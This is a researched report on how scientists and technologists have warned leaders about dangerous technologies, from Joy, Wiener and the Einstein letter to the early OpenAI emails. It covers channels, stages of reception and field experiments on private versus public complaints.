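# How scientists and technologists have warned industry leaders about dangerous technology, and how the warnings were received

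## What can a technologist with a warning do, and what does it mean for it to be received?

In this report, a warning is a claim by someone with relevant knowledge that a technology will or may cause serious harm unless somebody acts. Nuclear physicists, chemists, rocket engineers, geneticists and computer security researchers have all given such warnings about their own fields, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now do so often. A warning's reception is everything that the people it addresses and the press do in response. Reception is easy to misjudge, because a warning can become famous and still change very little.

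Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a long essay in the magazine Wired, warned about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, then a large maker of computers, and had led the design of an influential version of the Unix operating system. He argued that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large protected plants, while the new technologies would need mainly knowledge, so a small group or a single person could misuse them. He also warned that their products might copy themselves, so one accident could spread without limit. He asked for "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous research altogether, and cited as a precedent the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. To enforce this, he wanted inspection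 of commercial laboratories, an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath, and scientists willing to expose violations "even at high personal cost".

The press covered Joy's essay immediately. Markoff (2000) reported on it for the New York Times as the issue went on sale, and *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy* lists appearances on NPR, CNN, Good Morning America, Fox News and three other outlets within five days. According to Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), the Times of London reported comparisons with Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Six months later, Joy was still writing or speaking about the subject at least once a week (Dixon, 2000, in *Manifest Technology*).

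The industry responded much more coolly. "There has not been a broad outpouring of concern within the industry," Joy told Chaudhry (2000), in *Valley to Bill Joy*, within weeks of publication. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec told the same reporter that humans would turn into robots and that this was desirable; the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called relinquishment impossible, and foolish if other countries went ahead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, most industry leaders "politely discounted his suggestion as hysterical pessimism". Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive and Joy's boss, wrote to Wired that "maybe we all need to spend more time thinking about the issues", but his letter did not commit Sun to anything.

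Two replies dealt with Joy's argument at more length. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the Berkeley researcher Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They recalled forecasts from the 1950s of a nuclear plant in every home, which protest, accidents, regulation and treaties had kept from coming true. They thought Joy could see the technology coming but missed the social forces that would slow it. They also thought computers were about as far as ever from a five-year-old's command of language, a judgment that now looks wrong. Yet they granted that society often slows a technology because somebody has sounded an alarm, and complained that Joy had "thought little about how to respond" to his own. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, accepted the dangers and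 said he often defended their plausibility in debates. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that Joy's remedy was too broad, because closing whole fields would deny treatments to the sick and drive the work underground, to the least responsible people. He favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build devices able to replicate in the natural environment.

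Federal funding for nanotechnology rose despite Joy's warning, from $270 million in 2000 to $961 million in 2004, according to Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) in *Too Little, Too Late?*. President Clinton had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, an account by two of the initiative's White House advocates, Lane recalls "very little opposition" to it and singles out Joy as the exception. Print mentions of nanotechnology more than doubled in the year of Joy's essay, from 183 to 423, though the launch of the initiative probably explains part of the increase. Promoters of the field worked to discredit the idea of self-replicating machines and kept it out of most mainstream discussion.

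Joy may still have had some effect. Congress later required federal nanotechnology programmes to take ethical and environmental concerns into account, and Bennett and Sarewitz read this as a response to the public debate that began around the time of his essay. But the link is loose, because they trace one clause, on AI that exceeds human capacity, to the worries of a single representative, and the plan for a national research centre largely to home-state politics. Joy had asked for some nanotechnology research to stop, but the law paid for people to study the consequences while the research accelerated.

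### Stages of reception

The word "received" covers at least seven different events, and each would leave its own kind of evidence, so it is not much use to ask whether Joy's warning was received.

1. **Delivered.** The addressee has the message; a reply, a meeting or a comment on its contents would show it.
2. **Understood.** The addressee can restate the danger and the request in terms the sender would accept.
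3. **Believed.** The addressee thinks the danger likely enough to matter; internal documents and private decisions are better evidence than speeches.
4. **Acknowledged in public.** The company states that the risk exists or matters, whether or not it does anything about it.
5. **Answered with a promise.** The company names something it will do, preferably with a date and a way to check.
6. **Acted on.** Something changes that an outsider could point to, such as a cancelled project, a delayed product or a new budget.
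7. **Kept to over time.** The change survives a new chief executive, a rival's launch and a few bad quarters.

Joy's essay clearly reached the first stage. It mostly reached the second, since Merkle and Moravec rejected what he had actually proposed. But Joy complained in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003) that online readers could not easily tell his own words from his quotations of others, including the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski. McNealy's letter is a faint acknowledgement. No contemporary account records a company promising to give up a line of research.

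It is harder to tell whether a warning was believed, because a warning usually contains both a claim about danger and a request, and a listener can accept the claim and refuse the request, as Kurzweil did. So we have to ask separately whether the listener accepted the danger and whether they accepted the remedy. Otherwise a company that agrees about the risk but declines to change anything will look more responsive than it is.

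The stages don't have to come in order. A company may withdraw a product because its insurer insists, even if nobody in charge believes the engineer who first objected. It may also acknowledge a risk and promise to deal with it without believing in it, since a statement takes little effort. A response that loses the company money, time or market position carries more weight as evidence, because the company has little reason to fake it. An outsider who wants to know whether the company believed the warning needs proper methods of measurement, because belief leaves few public traces.

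### Channels

A channel is the route by which a warning reaches people who can act on it. The main channels differ in their audience and in what the sender gives up by using them.

| Channel | Addressee | Cost to the sender | What the sender gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter, paper or conversation | One leader or a few | Usually little beyond time | Public pressure; often any proof that the leader read it |
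| Internal report or memo | A manager, a safety team, sometimes the board | Goodwill, perhaps promotion | Control over who sees it next |
| Coordinated disclosure | The maker of a flawed product, then its users | Technical work, some legal risk | The freedom to publish at once |
| Disclosure to a regulator or legislator | An authority with legal powers | Possibly job, career and legal fees | Colleagues' trust; control over the inquiry |
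| Joint letter | Companies, governments or fellow researchers | Small, unless the signer works for an addressee | Exact wording, since every signer must accept the text |
| Resignation | The employer and, if explained, the public | Salary, shares, position | Access to information and a say in decisions |
| Essay, interview or news story | The public, and the industry through it | Time, ridicule, an employer's displeasure | Much of the control over how the story is told |

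In coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the maker and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. A joint letter is a public statement with many signatures. In the last row, the sender loses, among other things, control over the framing. Journalists, who have their own habits, choose what a story treats as the problem, its cause and its remedy.

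People rarely use one channel alone. Joy began privately, over dinner in Los Angeles with the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He then raised the matter at two Aspen Institute events and, in October 1999, in a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The academy could not print that talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), until Wired had published his essay, because of an agreement between Joy and the magazine. Wired gave him a far larger audience than the academy had, but few of its readers could do what he asked. Einstein's letter, to which the essay has been compared, went to a head of government.

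The choice of channel also affected what Joy wrote. He told Reiss in 2003 that the essay "wouldn't have been as striking" if he had proposed a set of solutions. He published a short list of suggestions in the Washington Post soon after the essay appeared, and wished it had received more attention. In their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), Brown and Duguid were fairly sympathetic, because hardly anyone knew what nanotechnology was and getting a hearing took "a good deal of shouting". But they also thought his remedies, such as individual scientists refusing dangerous work, looked weak compared with the threat he described. A proposal modest enough for a company to adopt may be too dull for a magazine cover, so it is risky to treat publicity as a step towards action.

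### Exit and voice, insiders and outsiders

The usual terms for an employee's choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) distinguished two reactions to an organisation in decline. Exit means leaving, as when a member quits or a customer buys elsewhere. Voice means pressing for change "from within". Hirschman called exit neat because "one either exits or one does not", whereas voice runs "all the way from faint grumbling to violent protest", as quoted in the Theopolis Institute's *President's Essay*.

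A memo to the boss is voice and a quiet resignation is exit. A quiet resignation gives the company little information, since the company can attribute it to pay, boredom or a better offer. A resignation with a public explanation combines exit and voice. Hirschman noticed something similar in the hippies of his day, who left ordinary society so conspicuously that he called them "actually closer to voice" than earlier Americans who had simply moved away (extract reprinted as Hirschman, 1994).

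Exit also weakens the position of the objectors who stay. The same extract describes voice as "fatally weakened" when the most valuable members go. In a technology company these are often the people who can most easily find other work, and when a concerned expert leaves, the remaining objectors are fewer and easier to overrule. But a credible threat to leave can give force to a complaint, and an objector who would never leave may be easy to ignore. Which effect is larger depends on how hard the person would be to replace.

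Hirschman's scheme covers the listener in less detail. He assumed that governments and firms, in the words of Public Books' *Listen Closely*, "would take heed of what they were hearing", so he took most of the seven stages for granted.

Exit is open only to insiders, people who work for the company or otherwise belong to it. An insider may have seen the test results, the internal arguments and the schedule, and can name the decision that needs to change. But the company pays the insider's salary and has usually required a confidentiality agreement. An outsider, such as an academic or a retired engineer, can speak more freely but often has to argue from public evidence, which the company can dismiss as incomplete. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses non-public information about wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

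Joy does not fit neatly on either side. He was a computer industry insider who sat on Sun's executive committee, according to Walker's interview with him. In genetics and nanotechnology, he called himself a generalist, and he built his case on published books. He revealed no secrets and remained Sun's chief scientist until September 2003. As Kurzweil observed, Joy's standing got him a hearing, but he had earned that standing in software, and it gave him no authority over any laboratory doing the work he feared.

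### Who can act, and what competes for their attention

In most companies the chief executive can delay a product or move staff to a safety problem. The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, though it depends heavily on management for what it knows. The owners elect the board, so it may have little real power over a founder who holds most of the votes. An engineer's memo normally starts several levels below these people. Any manager on the way up can stop or soften it, sometimes with good reason, since many technical alarms turn out to be minor.

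People who hear a warning also face other demands. The theologian Jennifer Cobb told Chaudhry that Silicon Valley was mostly concerned with building companies that could sell shares to the public "as fast as possible". Kurzweil, who shared Joy's fears, still wrote that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Executives have also heard many earlier warnings. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology. This is a poor answer to Joy's argument because it does not address his claim about self-replication, but it describes an executive's position rather well. Someone who hears many alarms and cannot check most of them will discount the next one, even if it is right.

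Asked in 2003 why investors kept putting money into the fields that worried him, Joy answered, "Because they don't have to pay the bill." A company pays little for an accident that mostly harms strangers, but it pays for caution immediately. Competition makes this worse, since a chief executive may fully believe a warning and still conclude that if the company stopped alone, a rival would do the work instead. Joy seems to have seen the difficulty from the start. In the week before his essay went on sale, he told Markoff he doubted that anyone could rein in these technologies in the commercial world.

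## Does sending a paper or a letter to a leader work?

A private letter can change what a leader does, but it first has to get past the assistants and advisers who decide what the leader sees. It also has to ask for something that the leader can decide. Letters from well-known senders do get read, but their requests cause more trouble than one might expect, and the request is probably why one of the earliest warnings about automation failed.

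### Wiener's letter to Walter Reuther

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded the study of control and communication in machines and living things with his book *Cybernetics* (1948). On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union, about factories that would run without employees. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) outlines the design. A small, cheap, fast computer would read photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments, and use the results to move shafts and other machinery. Sensors would report the shafts' position back to the computer so that it could correct its own work. Wiener thought the system was flexible enough to assemble cars. He guessed that unemployment would become critical in ten to twenty years, or within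 two if a war forced industry to replace drafted workers quickly.

A leading industrial corporation had recently asked Wiener whether it should go into making such control devices, and he had refused to advise it. The historian Noble describes in *Forces of Production* how Wiener had earlier declined to give information to a colleague on a military project, published an open letter about it in the Atlantic Monthly in January 1947, and then withdrawn from two professional meetings with military connections. But he told Reuther that refusing was not enough, because the method was obvious and other people would soon urge it on industry.

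He was right about that. In November 1946 the business magazine Fortune had printed "Machines Without Men", a proposal by two young Canadians for much the same combination of sensors, computers and automatic controls. Ford had an automation department, though its equipment was mostly mechanical and hydraulic and barely used computers. Noble reports that by October 1948 the department had approved about five hundred devices, which Ford expected to raise production by 20 per cent and eliminate a thousand jobs.

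Wiener proposed that the union either take part in producing the new machines and put the profits into an organisation that served labour, or try to suppress the ideas completely. He promised to support either course without payment, and offered to send chapters of his next book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. If Reuther did not think the matter worth his attention, Wiener would have to look for an industrial group with a decent labour policy, but he knew of none honest and strong enough to trust.

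Reuther telegraphed back four days later that he was "deeply interested" and wanted to talk as soon as the union had finished negotiating with Ford. He asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit (Noble, *Progress without People*, 1995). Few people who write to a stranger at the head of a large organisation can expect a better reply. The two men also stayed in touch. The Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists a folder of their correspondence on labour and automated manufacturing from 1949 to 1952.

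Even so, the union did not start making automatic machinery or try to suppress the idea, most likely because Reuther could do neither. As a union president, he could bargain over pay, hours and redundancies, but he had no laboratory or factory, and he could hardly suppress something that Fortune had already explained to its readers. He was also due to negotiate with Ford.

By November 1963, union leaders' resistance to automation was growing and most of them considered a 35-hour week necessary, a demand unions could bring to the bargaining table, according to The Harvard Crimson (1963). Nothing links this change to Wiener's letter. Reuther connected it to society's failure to deal with unemployment, which could explain it without the letter.

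Wiener himself blamed the readers. Adamson recounts in *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* that Wiener also warned a leader of the typographers' union that machines would take over the trade within a generation, as they did, and that the man more or less ignored him. Wiener concluded that a union official "comes too directly from the workbench" and is too busy with immediate problems to think about the future of his craft. This explanation has some merit, but it does not fit Reuther very well, since he replied within days and kept up the correspondence.

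Business audiences also listened to Wiener, but they drew their own conclusions. A few years after *Cybernetics* appeared, Time reported on a Manhattan dinner where he was the guest of honour of the Society for the Advancement of Management. He gave his usual warning that automatic factories might arrive faster than society could absorb the people they displaced. Audiences had often dismissed him as an alarmist, but this one did not laugh. A vice-president of Remington Rand responded by describing his company's computer, UNIVAC, which could calculate a complicated payroll for 10,000 employees in 40 minutes. He did not say how many clerks it would replace, and he assured the diners that "there is an ultimate good in every new tool".

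Another speaker, Luther Gulick of the Institute of Public Administration, was more worried. He estimated that machines could replace 78.4 per cent of the men in factories with more than a hundred workers, and that some 7.5 million people would lose their jobs to them within ten years. (Bailey points out in *Were the Luddites right?* that the mass unemployment did not come.) So the managers believed the technical half of Wiener's warning, and for at least one of them it was also good publicity for a product.

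### The value of a go-between

The best-known private warning about a technology had a much better messenger. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would use newly discovered uranium fission to build a bomb. He and another physicist, Eugene Wigner, went to see Albert Einstein at his holiday cabin on Long Island. At first they wanted his help to stop Belgium from selling Germany uranium from its mines in the Congo, because he knew the Belgian queen. Then Szilard met Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of President Roosevelt, who offered to deliver a letter to Roosevelt in person.

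The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) quotes Sachs's view that any public figure was "punch-drunk with printer's ink", so Roosevelt had to hear the message in a long meeting rather than read it. Sachs also thought that no scientist could sell it to Roosevelt. The letter went through several drafts, two of them after discussions with Sachs, and the final version ran to barely two double-spaced pages, according to Not Even Past. Einstein helped write and revise it and decide how to get it to the president, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

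All this care delayed the letter. Sachs had it by the middle of August but did not see Roosevelt until 11 October, because war had broken out in Europe and he would not hand it over without a proper meeting. Szilard grew so impatient that he considered finding another messenger. Accounts of the meeting differ. In the Library of Congress' *Einstein’s Fateful Letter* (2020), Sachs read the letter aloud and added comments. In the museum's account, he gave his own summary instead, and Roosevelt saw the point at once and told an aide, "This requires action!" In the official history adapted in OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money, and Sachs won him over only at a second meeting, over breakfast the next morning.

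If the official history is right, Sachs's breakfast with Roosevelt best shows what a go-between adds. Sachs knew Roosevelt and had his trust. Sachs could also address the president's doubt about funds in person and return the next day to try again, which a letter sent by post could not have done.

The requests were also modest. Einstein asked Roosevelt to appoint somebody to keep in touch with the physicists, to pay attention to the uranium supply, and, rather indirectly, to help with funding. A president could do the first in an afternoon. Roosevelt replied on 19 October that he had convened a board made up of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy, and that Sachs would work with it (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*).

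The letter achieved less after that than its fame suggests. Over the next few months the administration approved only $6,000 for experiments, according to HistoryNet. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that the bomb might well have come at about the same time without the letter. By his account, the committee had concluded by early 1941 that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon. The real push came from Britain, where a similar committee had found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. The British sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure that American officials understood this. He reached Vannevar Bush, a scientist who ran much of the government's research and could take the work away from the committee and speed it up. Einstein's letter got the government started, but it took a second warning,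 with better technical evidence and also delivered in person, to get it to build a bomb.

Szilard's next attempt failed. By 1945 he feared the use of an American bomb more than a German one, and he drafted a petition for the project's scientists to sign against using it on Japan. Neither President Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before the first bomb fell. Szilard had no one like Sachs to help him this time. He was also asking the government to hold back a weapon it had spent years building, which was a much harder request than the one he made in 1939, to look into a weapon.

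Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, found a different way to raise his worries about advanced AI. He became an early investor in the London AI company DeepMind and one of its directors. A director sees plans before they are final and can raise the same concern at every meeting, whereas most letter-writers get one chance. But Tallinn's investment also helped DeepMind to build AI, and his position was temporary, because Google bought the company in 2014 and took control. It is hard to name a decision that DeepMind made differently because of him, though private persuasion would leave few traces even if it worked.

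### An email from a rival

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, emailed Elon Musk directly on 2 January 2016, three weeks after Musk, Sam Altman and others had announced OpenAI, a new non-profit AI laboratory. Musk and his colleagues had been praising open-source AI, whose code and methods anyone can use, in interviews. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to a blog post from the previous month, "Should AI Be Open?", and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

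Musk forwarded the email to Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever, the laboratory's leading scientist, summarised the post's argument that if AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute this, and wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" less than an hour after Hassabis's email.

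Outsiders know about the message because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI. An earlier compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, has the sender's name blacked out, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints the message from the court papers under Hassabis's name.

The email worked very well as communication. The right people read it, and one of them, Sutskever, restated the argument accurately and accepted a good part of it. To his credit, he did so without mentioning who had sent it. Hassabis had an obvious interest in the matter, since openness was helping a new competitor hire researchers. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits.

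Yet no message in the published thread is addressed to Hassabis. Unless somebody answered him separately, he would not have known that OpenAI's leaders agreed with part of what he had written. A sender who gets no reply may reasonably but wrongly conclude that nobody cared.

OpenAI's later secrecy makes it easy to read too much into the exchange. In 2019 the company held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method, citing both competition and safety. The emails do show that, even in the laboratory's first month, OpenAI's leaders did not intend to share all their science for ever, and that Sutskever valued openness partly as a way to attract staff.

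Hassabis may not have changed anyone's mind. OpenAI's founders had expected limits on openness well before he wrote. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Sutskever might have held the same view even if Hassabis had never sent his email.

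The emails also don't show that the founders hid their reservations entirely. In March 2016 a fact-checker from Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording. The public did not hear the remark about recruitment. Nobody can tell from a one-word email in 2016 how much of the secrecy in 2023 came from concern about safety and how much from a wish to stay ahead of Google.

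### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

In cases like these, nobody knows what the leader would have done without the letter. A randomised trial addresses this problem by informing a random selection of leaders and comparing them with the rest. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports such a trial with 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a national convention. The researchers invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on a cheap way to raise tax revenue: sending taxpayers letters reminding them to pay. A local instructor explained the method, summarised the trials that had tested it, and gave each mayor a short printed brief to take home. The other 937 mayors received no invitation.

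Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which towns had been invited telephoned officials to ask whether their towns sent reminders. About 32 per cent of the uninvited towns did. The researchers estimated that attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

That figure needs some unpacking, because only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors turned up. Those who came may have been keener than the others to begin with, so a straight comparison of attenders with non-attenders would mislead. Hjort and colleagues instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and then scaled up the difference to allow for attendance:

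effect of attending = (adoption among invited − adoption among uninvited) ÷ (attendance among invited − attendance among uninvited)

Almost nobody in the uninvited group attended, so the estimated effect of attending implies that the invitation alone raised adoption by roughly four points. The estimated effect of attending has a standard error of 5.3 points, which gives a 95 per cent range from about zero to nearly 21 points. The trial is decent evidence that informing leaders can change policy, but it leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

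In a companion experiment on belief, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, how much they thought a programme for young children would help in their own towns, then offered to sell them the result of a real study for lottery tickets. The officials gave up tickets worth about $36 on average to see one. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it on average, and gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter did not change their estimates. The researchers found no general tendency to resist unwelcome findings, which is encouraging for anyone thinking of writing to a leader.

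The difficulty of getting a leader's attention probably carries over to the heads of technology companies. Most of the invited mayors did not come, even though they were already in the building, the host was trusted and the topic was useful (some never received the message, because the organisers had out-of-date contact details). A stranger's letter to a chief executive should do worse. The format is also worth copying. The mayors heard the case in person and could ask questions, much as Roosevelt did with Sachs, and they had a brief to pass on. In the trial, the beliefs of the towns' tax officials also became more accurate, although it was the mayors who had attended.

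The effect on action is much less likely to carry over. Reminder letters are cheap, easy and politically harmless, as the researchers stress, and they bring in money that mayors want. A company usually has to give up money to act on a warning. The mayors could also look at several completed trials of the letters, whereas warnings about a new technology often describe a harm that has not happened yet. And no mayor had to fear that sending the letters would let a neighbouring town get ahead. For an executive, the closest equivalent would be a cheap and proven safety measure that also pleased customers. The trial gives some reason to think that a well-delivered case for such a measure would succeed, but it provides very little evidence about how an executive would respond to a request to delay a product.

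### Warnings that recruit their readers

A reader may also believe a warning and do the opposite of what the sender hoped. To show that a technology is dangerous, the sender usually has to show that it is powerful, and a reader who accepts this may decide that the best protection is to get it first.

Sam Altman, then the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, set out this reasoning in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", run through some sort of non-profit. Musk replied within two hours that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman sent a fuller plan that made safety "a first-class requirement", and Musk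 agreed to all of it.

The argument has two weak steps. First, Altman moved from "nobody can stop this" to "we should do it", but even if nobody could stop AI altogether, it might still be possible to slow it down or to regulate whoever built it. In the June email he did mention a letter on regulation, but he suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way, because he thought more people would then support it. This may have been sound tactics, but it meant that the building came before the call for limits. Second, the argument assumes that a new laboratory would replace a less careful one, when it could just as well join the race as an extra competitor.

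Szilard's reasoning in 1939 was much the same. He could not stop German physicists from working on fission, so he wanted the United States to get there first. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that fear of a German bomb was the original motive for both the American and British efforts. But the German programme never came close to a weapon. Einstein said later that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". It would be unfair to call the letter a mistake, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was reasonable to fear given what its writers knew at the time. But a warning about a rival is hard to check while the rival is working in secret, and the leader who receives it may have built the weapon by the time the facts are known.

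Even Wiener, who hated the idea of helping industry replace its workers, suggested that the union help produce the machines. He thought somebody would build them anyway, and he preferred an owner who was on labour's side.

People who worry about AI still argue over whether the early warnings sped up its development. In February 2023, Altman wrote that in his opinion Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took it seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

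The founders' emails lend this some support. In November 2015 Musk wanted OpenAI to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each and asked them to ignore all counter-offers. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people. When a reporter told him in April that Mark Zuckerberg had called his fears about AI hysterical, Musk replied that the wise course was to spread AI's power widely, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." Musk's fear of AI, and of one company's control over it, therefore led him to fund more AI development.

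But the same emails also contain evidence that large companies were already bidding heavily for talent. In a list of what competitors were paying, Brockman noted one researcher on $800,000 a year at Facebook and another on about $765,000 at Google. Google had bought DeepMind nearly two years before OpenAI existed. With that much money in the field, somebody would probably have built powerful language models without any help from people who feared them. The warnings clearly affected who built advanced AI, and they seem to have made the competition fiercer. It is much harder to say whether they brought advanced AI forward by years, by months or not at all, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

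A sender can reduce, but probably not eliminate, the risk that a warning will lead its reader to build the technology. The letter's request also affects this risk. If a letter describes a powerful technology and a dangerous rival but doesn't request anything, the reader has to decide what to do, and people who run laboratories and companies tend to think of building something.

### The letters nobody sees

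The evidence so far comes from letters that became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they were. Wiener was famous, and a historian thought his letter worth printing in full. Hassabis's email came out because two founders of OpenAI ended up in court, where lawyers look for documents that help their side. After the war, as Wellerstein notes, the government slipped Einstein's letter into many early copies of its report on the bomb, which encouraged people to exaggerate Einstein's part. It suited the government that a well-known pacifist had thought the bomb necessary.

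Letters that failed mostly leave no record. Wiener told Reuther that he had made "repeated attempts" to reach the labour movement before, without success, and hardly anyone remembers those. For each warning that a leader answered, there may be ten or a thousand that an assistant filed away. Nobody knows the number, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Anyone who judges the method by its famous examples will almost certainly overestimate how often it works.

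There is a smaller bias in the other direction, because some private letters may have worked without anyone outside hearing of them. An executive who drops a risky plan after reading a letter has little reason to announce it, and may not even tell the person who wrote.

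## Is it better to warn a company in private or in public?

The usual argument for going public is that a company can ignore a private warning without anyone outside noticing. But people who feel attacked may stop listening, and publishing the details of a danger can help somebody exploit it. Cases alone can't settle the question, because the warnings people make public tend to differ from the ones they send privately. However, researchers in China have run a very large experiment in which nearly the same complaint went to some recipients privately and to others publicly.

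### Complaints about Chinese factories

China's environment ministry requires major industrial polluters to install instruments that measure what leaves their chimneys and drains. The hourly readings appear online next to the legal limits. By January 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than 75 per cent of the country's industrial air and water pollution. Anyone could see which plants were breaking the law, including the local environmental bureaus responsible for stopping them. About a third of the plants still broke a limit at some point in 2019.

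Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly assigned all these plants to three groups. If a plant in the control group (about a seventh of the total) broke a limit, the researchers did nothing. If a plant in the private group (five sevenths) did so, a volunteer complained out of public view by sending the local bureau a direct message, using a government website, calling a government hotline, or telephoning the plant. If a plant in the public group (the last seventh) did so, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau. Every complaint had the same core message, which named the plant, the pollutant and the date, and asked the recipient to look into it.

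The experiment ran from 6 May to 31 December 2020. Each day an algorithm flagged plants that had exceeded a limit in the previous 24 hours. Graduate students who did not know which group a plant was in then removed faulty readings, which left 5,366 real violations out of 12,596 flagged. Volunteers from three environmental organisations filed 2,941 complaints about them, at most one per plant each week.

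A plant in the control group had a 0.94 per cent chance of breaking a limit on any given day. Private complaints lowered that chance by about 24 per cent and public ones by about 62 per cent. These averages include the many plants that drew no complaint because they never broke a limit, so the effect on a plant that did receive one was much larger. Public complaints also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' waste gas by 12.2 per cent and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7 per cent, though the evidence for the water figure is weaker. Private complaints had no clear effect on either.

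The group most relevant to someone considering writing to a company is the one in which volunteers telephoned the plant. In their online appendix, Buntaine and colleagues estimate that a private call to the plant lowered the daily chance of a violation by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the control group's rate. The standard error is as large as the estimate, so the calls may have done nothing, or they may have cut violations by as much as a third. The researchers could not distinguish the effects of the four private channels, and calling both the plant and the government hotline had no measurable added effect. Companies and regulators both responded weakly, if at all, to private complaints, so it would be wrong to conclude that only regulators heed them.

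### Why the public complaints worked

Local regulators told the researchers that politicians pressed them not to hurt production, but that a public protest about pollution could end a career. A private complaint did little to change this balance, whereas a public post that might spread made it riskier for them to be lenient.

To test this explanation, Buntaine and colleagues paid a promotion company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to a random half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise got fewer than one on average. The extra attention raised the regulator's chance of replying from about 16 to 22 per cent and doubled the average length of the replies. The share of posts that led to a documented inspection rose by more than 60 per cent, from a base of 7 per cent. Ten likes is very little publicity, so the regulators were probably reacting to what might follow.

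Fear of customers does not seem to explain the result. Plants that made finished goods, which have more public image to protect, did not respond more than plants that supplied other factories. The posts also did not prompt other citizens to complain. The effect on violations was larger where the head of the local bureau was in the last three years of a five-year term, and so closer to a possible promotion, which fits the regulators' own account.

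Threats did much less than publicity. In some private complaints, volunteers threatened to go to the media or to a higher level of government if the regulator didn't respond. Neither threat had a detectable effect on whether the regulator replied or inspected the plant, although some of the estimates are imprecise. The regulator may not have believed the threats because they came from anonymous citizens.

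The experiment also suggests that a reply isn't a reliable sign of success. Regulators formally answered about 59 per cent of the private complaints that contained no threat and publicly answered 16 per cent of ordinary Weibo posts, yet the public posts reduced violations much more. The two reply rates aren't strictly comparable, because the plants that kept breaking limits differed between the groups, and a bureau could act on a post without answering it.

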